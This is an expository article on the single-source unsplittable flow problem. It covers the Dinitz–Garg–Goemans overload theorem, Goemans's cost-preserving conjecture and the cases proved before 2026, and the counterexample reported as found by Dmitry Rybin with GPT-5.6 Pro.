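# The disproof of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture by Dmitry Rybin and GPT-5.6 Pro

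## Flows that may be split and flows that may not

On 22 July 2026 the mathematician Dmitry Rybin published a network of seven points and nine one-way links that disproves a conjecture about routing indivisible shipments from a single source. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Pro had found the network after four short prompts from Rybin. He is a mathematics graduate of Russia's HSE University, according to Life.ru's *Математик из Нижнего Тагила опроверг с ChatGPT гипотезу 30-летней давности* (2026).

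*On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem* (Dinitz, Garg and Goemans, 1999) proved a theorem that limits how much extra traffic a link must take when shipments have to stay whole. That theorem still stands. Michel Goemans alone conjectured that one can meet the same limit without raising the cost, and Rybin and GPT-5.6 Pro disproved that conjecture. Press reports call it the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which conflates it with the theorem.

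### Networks, loads and costs

A directed network consists of points, called vertices, and one-way links between them, called arcs. One vertex, the source, supplies everything. Certain other vertices are terminals, and each has a demand, the amount it must receive. *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*, by Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), begins with a distributor that ships goods to several destinations over shared links. It is convenient in planning to send half of an order one way and half another, but in operation an individual shipment may have to travel along a single route. *Unsplittable Flows*, an MIT course project by Cho and Wein, gives an example in which the first terminal must receive apples, the second bananas and the third oranges, and each shipping route has a limit on the total fruit it can carry.

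Some data networks also keep a flow on one path. In a virtual circuit, the network fixes the path when a connection opens, and all the connection's data follow it. *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem* (Skutella, 2001) lists virtual-circuit routing among the areas whose problems are special cases of unsplittable flow.

A fractional flow may split a terminal's demand among several paths, in any proportions. An unsplittable flow is a fractional flow that sends each terminal's whole demand along one path. The load on an arc is the total amount that crosses it, for all terminals combined. Each arc also has a nonnegative cost per unit, and the cost of a flow is the sum over all arcs of the load times the cost per unit.

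A fractional flow can be recorded by its loads alone. Cho and Wein explain how to recover the paths from the loads by removing any flow that goes round in a cycle, breaking the rest into paths that start at the source, and assigning these paths, or fractions of them, to terminals until every demand is met. For an unsplittable flow, the solution is the choice of paths, and most sets of loads do not come from any such choice.

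A network is acyclic if no route along its arcs returns to its starting point. Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen (2023) point out in *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs* that one may assume the network is acyclic for Goemans's conjecture. Flow that circulates delivers nothing, so one can cancel it and then delete the arcs that carry nothing. Cancelling it lowers some loads and never raises the cost. A network is planar if one can draw it on a page with no two arcs crossing.

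An arborescence is a directed tree in which exactly one path leads from the source to each vertex. Splittable and unsplittable flows are the same on an arborescence, because all of a terminal's demand must take the same path. Ge and colleagues use this case as a baseline. The conjecture holds on every arborescence, so any counterexample needs terminals with more than one path from the source.

### How much overload a whole shipment causes

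Suppose a planner has a fractional flow and must now keep every shipment whole. Some arcs will probably carry more than before. Let D be the largest single demand in the network. The allowance, written λD, is the most by which the new load on any arc may exceed the fractional load:

unsplittable load ≤ fractional load + λD, on every arc.

With λ = 0 no load may rise at all. With λ = 1 each load may rise by as much as the largest shipment, and an unsplittable flow that keeps to this limit on every arc is an admissible routing. (For other values of λ, the value has to be given.)

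No allowance smaller than D works for all networks. An example with one terminal of demand 1, so that D = 1, and m parallel routes from the source shows why. The fractional flow sends 1/m along each route. An unsplittable flow has to use a single route, whose load rises from 1/m to 1, an excess of 1 − 1/m. The excess is 0.5 with two routes, 0.9 with ten, and 0.99 with a hundred. For any λ below 1, the excess is greater than λ when m is large enough; for λ = 0.95, 21 routes are enough.

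In the previous example, each route had far less capacity than the shipment needs. Dinitz and colleagues also give an instance in which every arc can carry any single shipment. In one version, every arc can carry 1 unit, four terminals demand 0.75 each and a fifth demands 1. Each of the four smaller shipments has only one possible path, and together these paths take up 0.75 on each of the four arcs that leave the source. A fractional flow can send a quarter of the last shipment along each of these arcs, using the remaining 0.25, but an unsplit shipment must take just one of them and overloads it by 0.75. With q small terminals of demand 1 − 1/q in place of the four, the overload is 1 − 1/q, the same bound as before.

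The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem is the matching good news: an allowance of D always suffices, so long as nobody minds what the routing costs.

### Why dividing shipments makes the problem easy

Finding a minimum-cost fractional flow is a linear programming problem. The unknowns are the loads on the arcs. At every vertex other than the source, the load coming in minus the load going out must equal the demand there. No load may be negative or, if the arcs have capacities (maximum loads), exceed its arc's capacity. The cost and these conditions are linear because they involve only sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input.

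A fractional flow can fit within the capacities exactly when, for every group of vertices that excludes the source, the arcs entering the group have enough total capacity for the total demand inside it.

Unsplittable flows have no comparably simple test. *Single-source unsplittable flow* (Kleinberg, 1996) introduced the problem and described it as NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

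The hardness of routing shipments whole can be seen in a network with two arcs. Both arcs run from the source to the same vertex, where three terminals have demands 5, 4 and 3, and each arc has a capacity of 6. If shipments may be split, sending half of each along each arc meets the capacities. But no assignment of whole shipments puts exactly 6 on each arc, and the best available puts 5 on one and 7 on the other. If a fourth shipment of 2 is added and both capacities are raised to 7, the whole shipments fit, with 5 + 2 on one arc and 4 + 3 on the other.

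The same construction works for any list of numbers if each capacity is set to half their total. An unsplittable flow then fits exactly when the list can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether this is possible is the Partition problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast general method for unsplittable flows would also solve Partition quickly. Bin packing and scheduling jobs on parallel machines are similarly special cases of unsplittable flow.

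The difficulty comes from demands of unequal size. If all demands and capacities equal 1, the question is whether the terminals can have paths that share no arc, and mathematicians have long known how to answer it. Skutella cites the fact that when all demands and capacities are multiples of one unit, there is a minimum-cost fractional flow in which the load on every arc is also a multiple of that unit. If each terminal's demand is exactly one unit, a planner can carry out that flow without splitting any demand.

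When arcs have costs, the unsplittable flow problem also includes the knapsack problem as a special case. Skutella turns each item into a terminal with two routes. One route is free but crosses a shared arc whose capacity is the size of the knapsack. The other is private, and sending the item along it costs the item's value. A minimum-cost unsplittable flow therefore sends the most valuable set of items that fits across the shared arc, and the rest along their private routes. Rybin's counterexample similarly gives each terminal one free path and one path with a cost.

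### Rounding, and an argument from averages

A fractional flow assigns each path a share of a terminal's demand, between 0 and 1. In an unsplittable flow, every share is 0 or 1. Rounding converts a fractional flow into an unsplittable one, and it is attractive because fractional flows can be computed efficiently. *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants*, by Swamy, Traub and colleagues (2025), explains that if a fractional flow respects fixed capacities, rounding it with allowance D gives an unsplittable flow that exceeds no capacity by more than D. If no fractional flow respects the capacities, no unsplittable flow does either.

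The obvious way to round, which sends each terminal's whole demand along the path with its largest share, can badly overload an arc. If ten terminals, each with demand 1, all send 0.6 over one arc and 0.4 over a parallel one, the rule puts all ten units on an arc that carried 6, an excess of four times D. With more terminals, the excess grows without limit. Sending six of the demands over the first arc and four over the second would cause no excess. The paths therefore have to be chosen together, and in a large network with many shared arcs it is far from clear how to do that.

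A weighted average of routings, which mathematicians call a convex combination, gives each routing a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the loads in those proportions. Its cost is the average of the routings' costs with the same weights. The flow on m parallel routes is such an average, with weight 1/m on each of the m possible unsplittable flows. If three routes have unit costs 3, 5 and 10, the fractional flow costs 6, the average of the three, and one of the unsplittable flows costs only 3.

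This holds generally. Let a fractional flow x be the average of unsplittable flows y₁, …, yₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ. Since cost is just load times a fixed price, summed over the arcs,

cost(x) = w₁·cost(y₁) + … + wₙ·cost(yₙ).

The costs on the right cannot all exceed their average, so at least one of the unsplittable flows costs no more than the fractional flow.

The argument does not depend on the prices, so if x is an average of admissible routings, Goemans's conjecture holds for x under every list of prices, though the routing that is cheap enough may differ from list to list. Traub and colleagues note that the converse also holds, so the conjecture is equivalent to the statement that x can always be written as such an average.

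This is because the weighted averages of a finite set of routings form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. If x lies outside it, a flat plane separates x from the polytope, and when the plane's coefficients are used as arc costs, x costs less than every admissible routing. Some of these costs may be negative. In an acyclic network, one can make them all nonnegative by adding amounts to the arcs that sum to the same total along every path to a given terminal, which leaves the comparison unchanged. Finding a counterexample therefore means finding a fractional flow outside the polytope of its admissible routings.

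Linear programming is good at finding the corners of polytopes, which is enough for some well-known problems because the corners of the fractional polytope are exactly the whole-number solutions. Swamy and colleagues use a two-arc example to show that unsplittable flows do not have this property. With two demands of 1 and two parallel arcs, the possible loads form a line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Putting one shipment on each arc is an unsplittable flow, but its load, (1, 1), is in the middle of the segment and not at a corner.

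### What a counterexample must contain

Goemans conjectured that for every network, set of demands, fractional flow and list of nonnegative prices, some admissible routing costs no more than the fractional flow. A single counterexample is enough to refute this. To establish one, a paper must give a specific network, with its demands, prices and a fractional flow, and prove that every admissible routing costs more than that flow.

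The last step is short in a small network. Each terminal has a finite number of paths, so one can check every combination and find in each case either an arc loaded beyond its allowance or a total cost above the fractional one. Rybin's example has three terminals with two paths each, which makes eight combinations. Its fractional flow costs 58. In *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof-checking program Isabelle to confirm that every admissible routing costs at least 60.

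The check is easy only because the example is small. Forty terminals with two paths each would make about a trillion combinations, so a proof would need a shortcut. The list of paths must also be complete, since an overlooked path might have a lower cost. Ramos and colleagues therefore used Isabelle to classify every path from the source to a terminal before comparing any costs.

Finding the counterexample is harder than checking it, because one has to choose a network, demands, a division of the flow and prices that all fit together. Before July 2026, nobody knew whether a counterexample existed, and a search that found nothing was also what one would expect if Goemans was right.

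## 1996 to 1999: the theorem that bounds overload

Jon Kleinberg presented the single-source problem at the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science in October 1996. He also studied it in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Approximation algorithms for disjoint paths problems* (1996), which Michel Goemans advised. Cosares and Saniee had already studied optical-fibre rings in which each demand must be sent whole, either clockwise or counter-clockwise. Séguin-Charbonneau's *Confluent, bifurcated and unsplittable flows* (2009) credits them with introducing unsplittable flows and Kleinberg with naming them.

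*Single-source unsplittable flow* starts from Menger's theorem, the classical result on paths that share no arc. Kleinberg's generalisation allows any demands up to 1 and any capacities of at least 1, so every arc can carry any single shipment, and an arc can be overloaded only when several shipments use it.

Because the exact problem is NP-hard, Kleinberg looked for approximate answers to three related questions. The first is how much all capacities must grow before an unsplittable flow fits; the smallest such factor is called the congestion. The second is how few rounds are needed to route every terminal, where a round is a batch of terminals that fits within the capacities by itself. The third is how much of the total demand fits in a single round.

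### Machine scheduling as a routing problem

Suppose a workshop must finish a list of jobs by time T, and each job can run only on certain machines. Dinitz and colleagues turn this into a two-layer network, with an arc of capacity T from the source to each machine and an arc of unlimited capacity from each machine to every job it can process. Each job is a terminal whose demand is its processing time. The load on the arc into a machine is that machine's total running time, so an unsplittable flow within the capacities is a schedule that meets the deadline.

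Three two-hour jobs that can run on either of two machines take three hours in total if they can be divided between the machines, but four if they can't, because one machine has to run two of them. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos had proved in 1990 that if a schedule with divided jobs finishes by time T, some schedule of whole jobs finishes by T plus the length of the longest job. An allowance of D was therefore already known to suffice for networks of this shape. General networks, in which paths may branch and rejoin many times, were harder.

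Skutella notes that the work of Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos on the scheduling problem also implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a congestion below 3/2 times the optimum, unless P = NP.

### The first guarantees

Kleinberg's algorithm for directed networks guarantees congestion of at most 16 times the optimum. For undirected networks, whose links carry flow both ways, the factor is about 8.25. Séguin-Charbonneau sketches the method, which covers the network with trees that hold roughly equal demand, with no link belonging to many trees. It then picks a leader in each tree, finds a path between the leader and the source, and connects the tree's terminals to the leader along the tree.

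A year later Kolliopoulos and Stein (1997), in *Improved approximation algorithms for unsplittable flow problems*, brought the congestion factor down to 3.23. Their algorithm starts with a fractional flow and modifies it, grouping terminals with similar demands and solving each group separately, which removes most of the difficulty caused by unequal demands. The same approach showed that 13 rounds are enough, where Kleinberg had proved only that some constant number is, and it routed at least 0.075 of the largest total demand that fits in one round. Skutella also credits them with a version for networks with edge costs, which guarantees a factor of 3 for congestion and 2 for cost.

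Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Goemans improved all three constants, to 2 for the congestion factor, 5 for the number of rounds and 0.226 for the share of the demand. Their paper appeared at the same symposium in 1998 and in *Combinatorica* in 1999. Like most of the earlier results, these assume that every arc can carry the largest demand. All three new results depend on one theorem about overload, which doesn't need that assumption.

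### The exact statement

Take any network with one source, any demands, and any fractional flow that meets them. The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem says that there is an unsplittable flow, computable in polynomial time, for which

unsplittable load < fractional load + D, on every arc.

The inequality is strict, although later papers often state the theorem with "at most". When all loads and demands are whole numbers, strictness lowers the bound on the excess from D to D − 1. The strict inequality also fits the earlier examples, whose excess approaches D without reaching it.

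The proof also shows that every arc the new routing uses carries some demand whose removal would leave less than the original fractional load, so all the excess on an arc comes from a single shipment. Dinitz and colleagues also report a refinement by Leonid Zosin, who showed that the overload can stay below D even after one chosen terminal's demand rises to D.

If a fractional flow fits within the capacities, the unsplittable load on an arc of capacity c is below c + D. Since c is at least D, the load is below 2c, which gives the factor of 2 for congestion. If no fractional flow fits, the algorithm first multiplies all the capacities by the smallest factor α that makes one fit. The unsplittable load is then below αc + D, which is at most 2αc, and no unsplittable flow fits with a factor smaller than α.

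To show that five rounds suffice, suppose again that a fractional flow fits, and let m be the smallest capacity. The demands of at most m/2 need at most two rounds. To see this, consider two copies of the network, each carrying half of the fractional flow for these demands, and let every terminal receive its shipment from either copy. By the theorem, the load on an arc of capacity c is less than c/2 + m/2 in each copy. This is at most c, so each copy gives one round.

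Demands above m/2 need three copies, each with a third of the flow. If c is at least 1.5m, the load in a copy is below c/3 + m, which is at most c. If c is smaller, c/3 is below m/2, so the stronger form of the theorem allows at most one large shipment on each arc, and a single shipment always fits.

### Moving the terminals back to the source

The algorithm builds each path backwards. When it chooses the arc by which a shipment enters its terminal's current vertex, it subtracts the shipment's demand from that arc's load and moves the terminal to the arc's starting point. This leaves a smaller problem of the same kind.

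1. Make the network acyclic by cancelling circulating flow and deleting empty arcs, so that "closer to the source" has a clear meaning.
2. If some arc into a terminal's vertex carries at least the terminal's demand, move the terminal back along that arc. Repeat until no terminal can move.
3. Mark the singular arcs. An arc is singular if neither its end vertex nor any vertex reachable from there has more than one outgoing arc. Flow that has crossed a singular arc has only one way to go.
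4. Find an alternating cycle. Start at any vertex and go forward along arcs for as long as possible. The walk can stop only at a vertex that holds a terminal. From there, go backward along a different incoming arc, and keep going backward until a vertex offers another way forward. Continue in this manner until the walk returns to a vertex it has already visited.
5. Reduce the load on every forward arc of the cycle, and raise it on every backward arc, by the same amount. Stop when a forward arc is empty, or when the load on a backward arc reaches the demand of a terminal at its end.
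6. Move terminals again, now under a stricter rule. A terminal may cross a non-singular arc that carries at least its demand, but it may cross a singular arc only if the load equals its demand exactly. If both kinds of move are possible, the exact match comes first.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat until every terminal has reached the source. Each shipment then follows its terminal's route in reverse. Pushing flow around a cycle, as in step 5, is called augmentation. It keeps the flow balanced because the total inflow and outflow at each vertex on the cycle either stay the same or change by the same amount.

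### A run with numbers

Dinitz and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network with a source s and three other vertices u, v and w. A terminal at v has demand 7 and a terminal at w has demand 4, so D = 7. The fractional flow sends 8 units from s to u, 3 from s to v, 6 from u to v, 2 from u to w, and 2 from v to w.

Neither terminal can move at first, because the arcs into v carry 3 and 6, both less than 7, and the arcs into w carry 2 each, less than 4. Every arc except s→u is singular, because u is the only vertex other than the source with two outgoing arcs.

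The walk starts at u and goes forward along u→w. No arc leaves w, so the walk turns back along v→w. It continues back along s→v, because v has no other outgoing arc, and then goes forward along s→u, which closes the cycle. Augmenting by 2 units empties u→w and raises the flow on v→w to 4, the demand of the terminal at w. That terminal moves back to v, and both u→w and v→w disappear.

Two terminals are now at v, with 5 units arriving from s and 6 from u. The smaller terminal has demand 4, but it cannot move yet because both arcs are singular and neither carries exactly 4 units. The next cycle goes forward from u to v, backward to s and forward to u. Shifting two more units from the forward arcs to the backward arc raises the load on s→v to 7 and lowers the loads on u→v and s→u to 4. The terminal with demand 7 then moves directly to the source, and the one with demand 4 moves to u and then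 to the source.

| Arc | Fractional load | After first augmentation | After second augmentation | Unsplittable load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→u | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| s→v | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| u→v | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| u→w | 2 | 0 | removed | 0 |
| v→w | 2 | 4 | removed | 4 |

The shipment of 7 follows s→v and the shipment of 4 follows s→u→v→w. The largest excess is 4, on s→v, below the limit of 7.

### Why no arc gains D or more

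Augmentation adds flow only to backward arcs, and every backward arc is singular. A backward path starts at a vertex with no outgoing arcs and continues only through vertices with a single outgoing arc, so its arcs meet the definition of singular. The algorithm deletes arcs but never creates them, so a singular arc stays singular.

An arc that starts with fractional load x can only lose load until it becomes singular. Each terminal that crosses the arc in this period reduces the load by that terminal's demand. The load never goes below zero, so these demands add up to at most x. If they add up to exactly x, the arc is empty and disappears, so no other terminal can cross it.

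Once the arc is singular, augmentations may raise its load, perhaps several times. But a terminal can now cross the arc only if the load equals that terminal's demand, and the crossing empties the arc and removes it. So at most one more terminal can cross. If one does, the demands that crossed earlier add up to less than x and the last adds at most D, so the total is less than x + D.

This proves the bound on overload, provided the algorithm never gets stuck. It could get stuck only at a terminal's vertex with a single incoming arc, where the walk would have no second arc to turn back along. A terminal whose demand is larger than the load on each incoming arc must receive flow along at least two arcs. A terminal that the stricter rule has held back, such as the one with demand 4 in the second round of the example, needs more care.

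Dinitz and colleagues show that such a terminal can arise only by crossing the last outgoing arc of its new vertex and removing that arc. This can happen at most once per vertex. The terminal was held back because some incoming arc carries more flow than the terminal's demand. Since no arcs leave the vertex any more, the surplus must go to another terminal there. That second terminal's demand is larger than the flow on each incoming arc, so the vertex has at least two incoming arcs. In the example, the second terminal is the one with demand 7.

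Each augmentation removes at least one arc, so a graph with m arcs needs at most m augmentations. With n vertices and k terminals, the algorithm runs in O(nm + km) time.

### A shorter proof from 2022

In *Single source unsplittable flows with arc-wise lower and upper bounds* (2022), Morell and Skutella gave a one-page proof that instead starts with any unsplittable flow, however overloaded, and reroutes whole shipments until the loads are acceptable.

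They call a vertex reachable if some path from the source to it has no arc carrying more than its fractional load. Any shipment that passes through a reachable vertex can switch to this path between the source and that vertex. Each arc on the path then exceeds its fractional load by at most that shipment's demand. The main step is to show that every vertex becomes reachable after enough such switches.

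Suppose some vertices never become reachable, and let X be the set of those that can. Every arc leaving X must carry more than its fractional load, or the vertex at its end would also belong to X. In both the unsplittable and the fractional flow, the net flow out of X equals the demand outside X. The unsplittable flow sends more out of X, so it must also bring more back, which means at least one shipment leaves X and returns. Once the vertex where it re-enters X is reachable, the shipment can switch to a path inside X, which reduces the returning flow. No switch raises the returning flow, and there are only finitely many unsplittable flows, so these reductions cannot continue forever.

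The proof then handles the terminals one at a time, making each terminal's vertex reachable and rerouting its shipment. Later switches cannot break the bound, because an arc receives a new shipment only when its load is at or below the fractional value. In the network above, suppose both shipments start on s→v, which then carries 11 units against a limit of 10. Vertex w is reachable through u, so the shipment of 4 switches to s→u→w. Vertex v is then also reachable through u, and the shipment of 7 switches to s→u→v. The arc s→u ends with 11 units, 3 more than its fractional load.

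### Where the price drops out

The two methods produced different routings on the same network, and neither method used arc costs. Suppose s→v costs 1 per unit and every other arc costs 0. The fractional flow then costs 3, the routing from the 1999 algorithm costs 7, and the routing that sends both shipments through u costs 0.

The 1999 algorithm could also have found the free routing. After the first walk turned back from w to v, it could have continued back to u instead of s, and suitable later choices would then have sent both shipments through u. The rules allow either choice and give no preference to the cheaper routing.

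Only augmentation changes the total cost. Moving a terminal leaves it the same, because the terminal's demand passes from the remaining flow to the finished routing. Each unit pushed around a cycle adds the costs of the backward arcs and subtracts those of the forward arcs, so the total cost rises whenever the backward arcs together cost more than the forward arcs. In the run above, it rose from 3 to 5 and then to 7.

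The proof needs a fixed direction for every augmentation, and that direction may raise the cost. Algorithms for minimum-cost flow avoid this by pushing flow round the cycle in whichever direction does not raise the cost. Reversing the direction here would add flow to the forward arcs. These need not be singular, so any number of terminals may still cross them, and the argument that limits the overload no longer applies. In the example, reversing the first cycle would add flow to s→u, the one arc that is not singular.

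Choosing the cycles more carefully does not always help. Skutella gives a network with six terminals in which only two arcs have a nonzero cost and the only fractional flow within the capacities costs 2ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small. After the first four terminals have moved, only two alternating cycles remain, and each pushes flow onto an arc with cost 1. The algorithm then routes a whole shipment across that arc, so the total cost is at least 1, which is at least fifty times the fractional cost when ε = 0.01.

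Morell and Skutella's proof does not limit the cost either, because whether a path qualifies for a switch depends only on its loads. But a cheap admissible routing may still exist when one procedure produces an expensive result, and Goemans soon conjectured that one always does.

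## 2000 to 2022: Goemans's cost conjecture and the first cases proved

Goemans conjectured that the overload limit in the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem still holds when the new routing may not cost more than the old one. Take any network with one source, any demands with largest value D, any fractional flow x that meets them, and any nonnegative costs per unit. Then, according to the conjecture, there is an unsplittable flow y with

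y(a) ≤ x(a) + D on every arc a, and cost(y) ≤ cost(x).

Published versions of the conjecture differ slightly. Ge and colleagues ask only that y exists, while Traub and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues also ask for a polynomial-time algorithm that finds it. A network with no such y refutes both versions. The 1999 theorem keeps the excess strictly below D, but the usual form of the conjecture allows it to equal D, so a counterexample to the usual form also refutes the strict form.

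### A conjecture from January 2000

Skutella recorded the conjecture in the closing remarks of his paper on unsplittable flows with costs, citing a personal communication from Goemans in January 2000. He thanked Goemans for motivating the research by pointing out the conjecture. The journal received the manuscript in August 2000 and published it online in October 2001 and in print in 2002. Ge and colleagues take the January 2000 date from a later paper, *Single-source k-splittable min-cost flows* (Salazar and Skutella, 2009). That paper studies a relaxed problem in which each shipment may use up to k paths. In it, Salazar and Skutella call the original problem with costs "a famous open question".

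The conjecture was about 26 and a half years old when Rybin published the counterexample. The 30 years in Life.ru's headline matches the age of the routing problem, which Kleinberg introduced in 1996. In December 2024, Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode called the conjecture 25 years old in *Integer and Unsplittable Multiflows in Series-Parallel Digraphs*, which was almost exactly right.

### The conjecture without prices

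The conjecture can be stated without costs, in terms of weighted averages of admissible routings. If the network may contain cycles, a counterexample exists exactly when, for some fractional flow x, every such average puts more load than x on at least one arc.

If the average is no higher than x on any arc of an acyclic network, the two must be equal. Both deliver the same demands, so subtracting the average from x leaves a flow that delivers nothing. Any nonzero flow of this kind must go round a cycle, and the network has no cycles. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues therefore state the conjecture with x equal to the average.

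The network that Dinitz and colleagues used to illustrate their algorithm passes this test. It has demands of 7 at v and 4 at w, and three admissible routings are enough:

| Weight | Path of the shipment of 7 | Path of the shipment of 4 | Load on s→v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | s→u→v | s→v→w | 4 |
| 5/14 | s→u→v | s→u→w | 0 |
| 1/7 | s→v | s→u→w | 7 |

The average load on s→v is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, the same as in the fractional flow, and the average loads on the other four arcs match too. So for any prices on the five arcs, at least one of these three routings costs no more than the fractional flow.

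### Equal demands

Goemans's conjecture looked plausible partly because researchers had proved it in several special cases, with an allowance of D and no increase in cost. The simplest is when all demands are equal.

If flow is measured in units of the common demand, every shipment has size 1 and D = 1. Some arcs may carry fractional loads. A vertex that touches one of these arcs must touch another, because its inflow and outflow differ by a whole number. One can therefore walk along these arcs, ignoring their directions, until the walk closes into a cycle.

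Pushing flow around this cycle in opposite directions changes the cost by opposite amounts, so at least one direction does not raise the cost. We push flow in that direction until some load on the cycle becomes a whole number, then look for another cycle among the arcs that still have fractional loads. In a network with m arcs, every load is a whole number after at most m rounds.

No load passes a whole number as it changes, so each ends up at its original value rounded up or down. The resulting flow breaks up into one-unit paths, one for each terminal. This is an unsplittable flow that costs no more than x and exceeds it by less than 1, and hence by less than D, on every arc. The argument is the standard proof that minimum-cost flow has whole-number solutions. Unlike the 1999 algorithm, it leaves the direction of each push free, so the direction can be chosen based on cost.

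### Scheduling with costs

Cho and Wein outline a proof by Shmoys and Tardos that covers two-layer scheduling networks, where assigning a job to a machine has a cost. The proof reduces these networks to the case of equal demands.

For each machine, the rounding method takes the fractions of jobs that the fractional schedule gives it and packs them into bins in order of job length, longest first. Each bin holds a total fraction of 1, so a job's fraction is sometimes split between two bins. If each job counts as one unit regardless of its length, the equal-demand argument then assigns whole jobs to bins, with at most one job per bin and no rise in cost.

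No job in a machine's second bin is longer than any job in the first. Since the first bin is full, its total running time is at least the length of the job the machine takes from the second. Likewise, the job taken from each later bin is no longer than the total running time of the bin before it. The job taken from the first bin has no earlier bin to bound it, but its length is at most D, so the machine's running time rises by at most D.

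For example, suppose a machine runs half of each of four jobs that take 6, 5, 3 and 2 hours, for a total of 8 hours. The first bin holds the halves of the two longer jobs, and the second holds the halves of the two shorter ones. The machine can receive at most the 6-hour and 3-hour jobs, a total of 9 hours, which is well within the 14 hours the allowance permits.

Cho and Wein tried and failed to extend this argument to networks with three layers. In a two-layer network, shipments to different terminals can share only the arcs that leave the source, which lets the proof treat each machine's bins separately.

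### Demands that divide one another

Skutella proved the conjecture for general networks when, of any two demands, one is a whole multiple of the other. Demands of 12, 6, 6 and 3 qualify, for example, but 3 and 2 do not. His algorithm routes the shipments in stages, one for each distinct demand, starting with the smallest.

1. Give every arc a capacity equal to its current load, rounded up to a multiple of d.
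2. Find a minimum-cost flow within these capacities whose loads are all multiples of d. Such a flow exists because all the remaining demands are multiples of d, and it costs no more than the current flow.
3. Send each shipment of size d along a path on which every arc carries at least d. Subtract these shipments from the flow and go on to the next larger demand.

Suppose two parallel arcs, A and B, lead to a vertex where three terminals have demands 4, 2 and 1. Arc A is free and B costs 1 per unit of flow. The fractional flow puts 3.4 on A and 3.6 on B, so it costs 3.6. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the loads on A and B, in that order.

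| Shipment in this stage | Flow still to route | After rounding | Path | Total, including earlier shipments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4, 3.6 | 4, 3 | A | 4, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | A | 5, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | A | 7, 0 | 0 |

The load on A rises by 0.6, then by 1, then by 2, which makes 3.6 in all and stays below D = 4.

The same sum works in every network. The first stage adds less than 1 to any arc. All remaining loads are then whole numbers, so rounding one up to a multiple of 2 adds at most 1. After that, every load is a multiple of 2, so rounding it up to a multiple of 4 adds at most 2. The total is less than 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. For a general list of demands, each stage adds at most the difference between its demand and the previous one, so the total is less than D.

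By the end of the stage that handles the largest shipment on an arc, the arc's load has risen by less than that shipment's demand, and no later stage sends anything over the arc. The other shipments on the arc therefore add up to less than the original load.

The method fails at the first stage when the demands are 3 and 2, because the total demand is 5 and no flow made up of multiples of 2 can deliver it. Skutella's theorem implies that any counterexample must have two demands of which neither is a multiple of the other. Rybin's network has demands of 15, 10 and 15.

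### Rounding arbitrary demands

For arbitrary demands, Skutella first rounds each one down to the nearest power of 2 times the smallest demand. For example, demands of 3, 5, 7 and 13 become 3, 3, 6 and 12. Each terminal keeps more than half of its demand, and each rounded demand divides every larger one.

The fractional flow now delivers more than the rounded demands require. Skutella removes the surplus one terminal at a time, always from the most expensive path still carrying flow to that terminal. The staged algorithm then chooses a path for each rounded demand, and the full demand is sent along the same path.

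This order keeps the final cost at or below the original cost. The staged algorithm's routing costs no more than the flow that remains after the removal. Restoring the full demands adds back the amounts that Skutella removed, but along paths that still carried flow afterwards. Those paths cost no more than the ones that lost flow, because Skutella removed flow from the most expensive paths first. Kolliopoulos and Stein had rounded demands up instead of down, which could double the cost.

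The loads are harder to control. On any arc, all the rounded shipments except the largest add up to less than the original load, and the full shipments are less than twice as large as the rounded ones. The largest adds at most D, so

unsplittable load < 2 × fractional load + D.

If every arc can carry the largest shipment, this gives an unsplittable flow that stays within a given budget and has congestion at most 3 times the smallest possible for that budget. When the demands divide one another, the factor is 2, the same as in the 1999 result without costs. Skutella also showed that if a fractional flow fits within the capacities, eight rounds are enough to route every shipment at a total cost no higher than that flow's. Dinitz and colleagues had shown that five rounds are enough when there are no costs.

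A finer rounding, which splits the terminals into two groups and treats them separately, lowers the bound to about 1.41 times the fractional load plus 1.71 D. This improves on the first bound for arcs with a fractional load above about 1.2 D. For an arc with a fractional load of 10 D, the two bounds are 21 D and about 15.8 D, while Goemans's conjecture would allow only 11 D. The gap between Skutella's bounds and the conjectured one grows with the load, so his method does not prove the conjecture even if the added D is replaced by a larger fixed amount, such as 5 D or 100 D.

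Traub and colleagues describe an earlier procedure that comes close in a different way. It writes any fractional flow as a weighted average of unsplittable flows, but each of these flows delivers demands altered by a factor of at most 2. The alterations cancel out in the average. If each unsplittable flow delivered the true demands, the conjecture would follow.

### Loads that fall too low

Goemans's conjecture sets no limit on how much load an arc may lose. Morell and Skutella studied the opposite problem and proved in 2022 that for any fractional flow on an acyclic network, some unsplittable flow satisfies

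unsplittable load ≥ fractional load − D, on every arc.

This matters when arcs must carry minimum loads. The shortfall cannot always be kept well below D. If four shipments of size 1 are split evenly over five parallel arcs, each arc carries 0.8, but sending each shipment whole leaves at least one arc empty, a shortfall of 0.8. With n shipments and n + 1 arcs, the shortfall is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which approaches D = 1 as n grows.

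The proof resembles Morell and Skutella's short proof of the 1999 theorem and again reroutes whole shipments. A shipment may replace the part of its path from the source to some vertex with any other path to that vertex, but only if every arc on the replaced part carries at least its fractional load. Morell and Skutella show that a series of such switches can bring any chosen arc up to its fractional load, and they treat the arcs one after another. Once an arc has reached its fractional load, its load cannot later fall more than D below that value, because shipments may leave the arc only while its load is at or above the fractional value.

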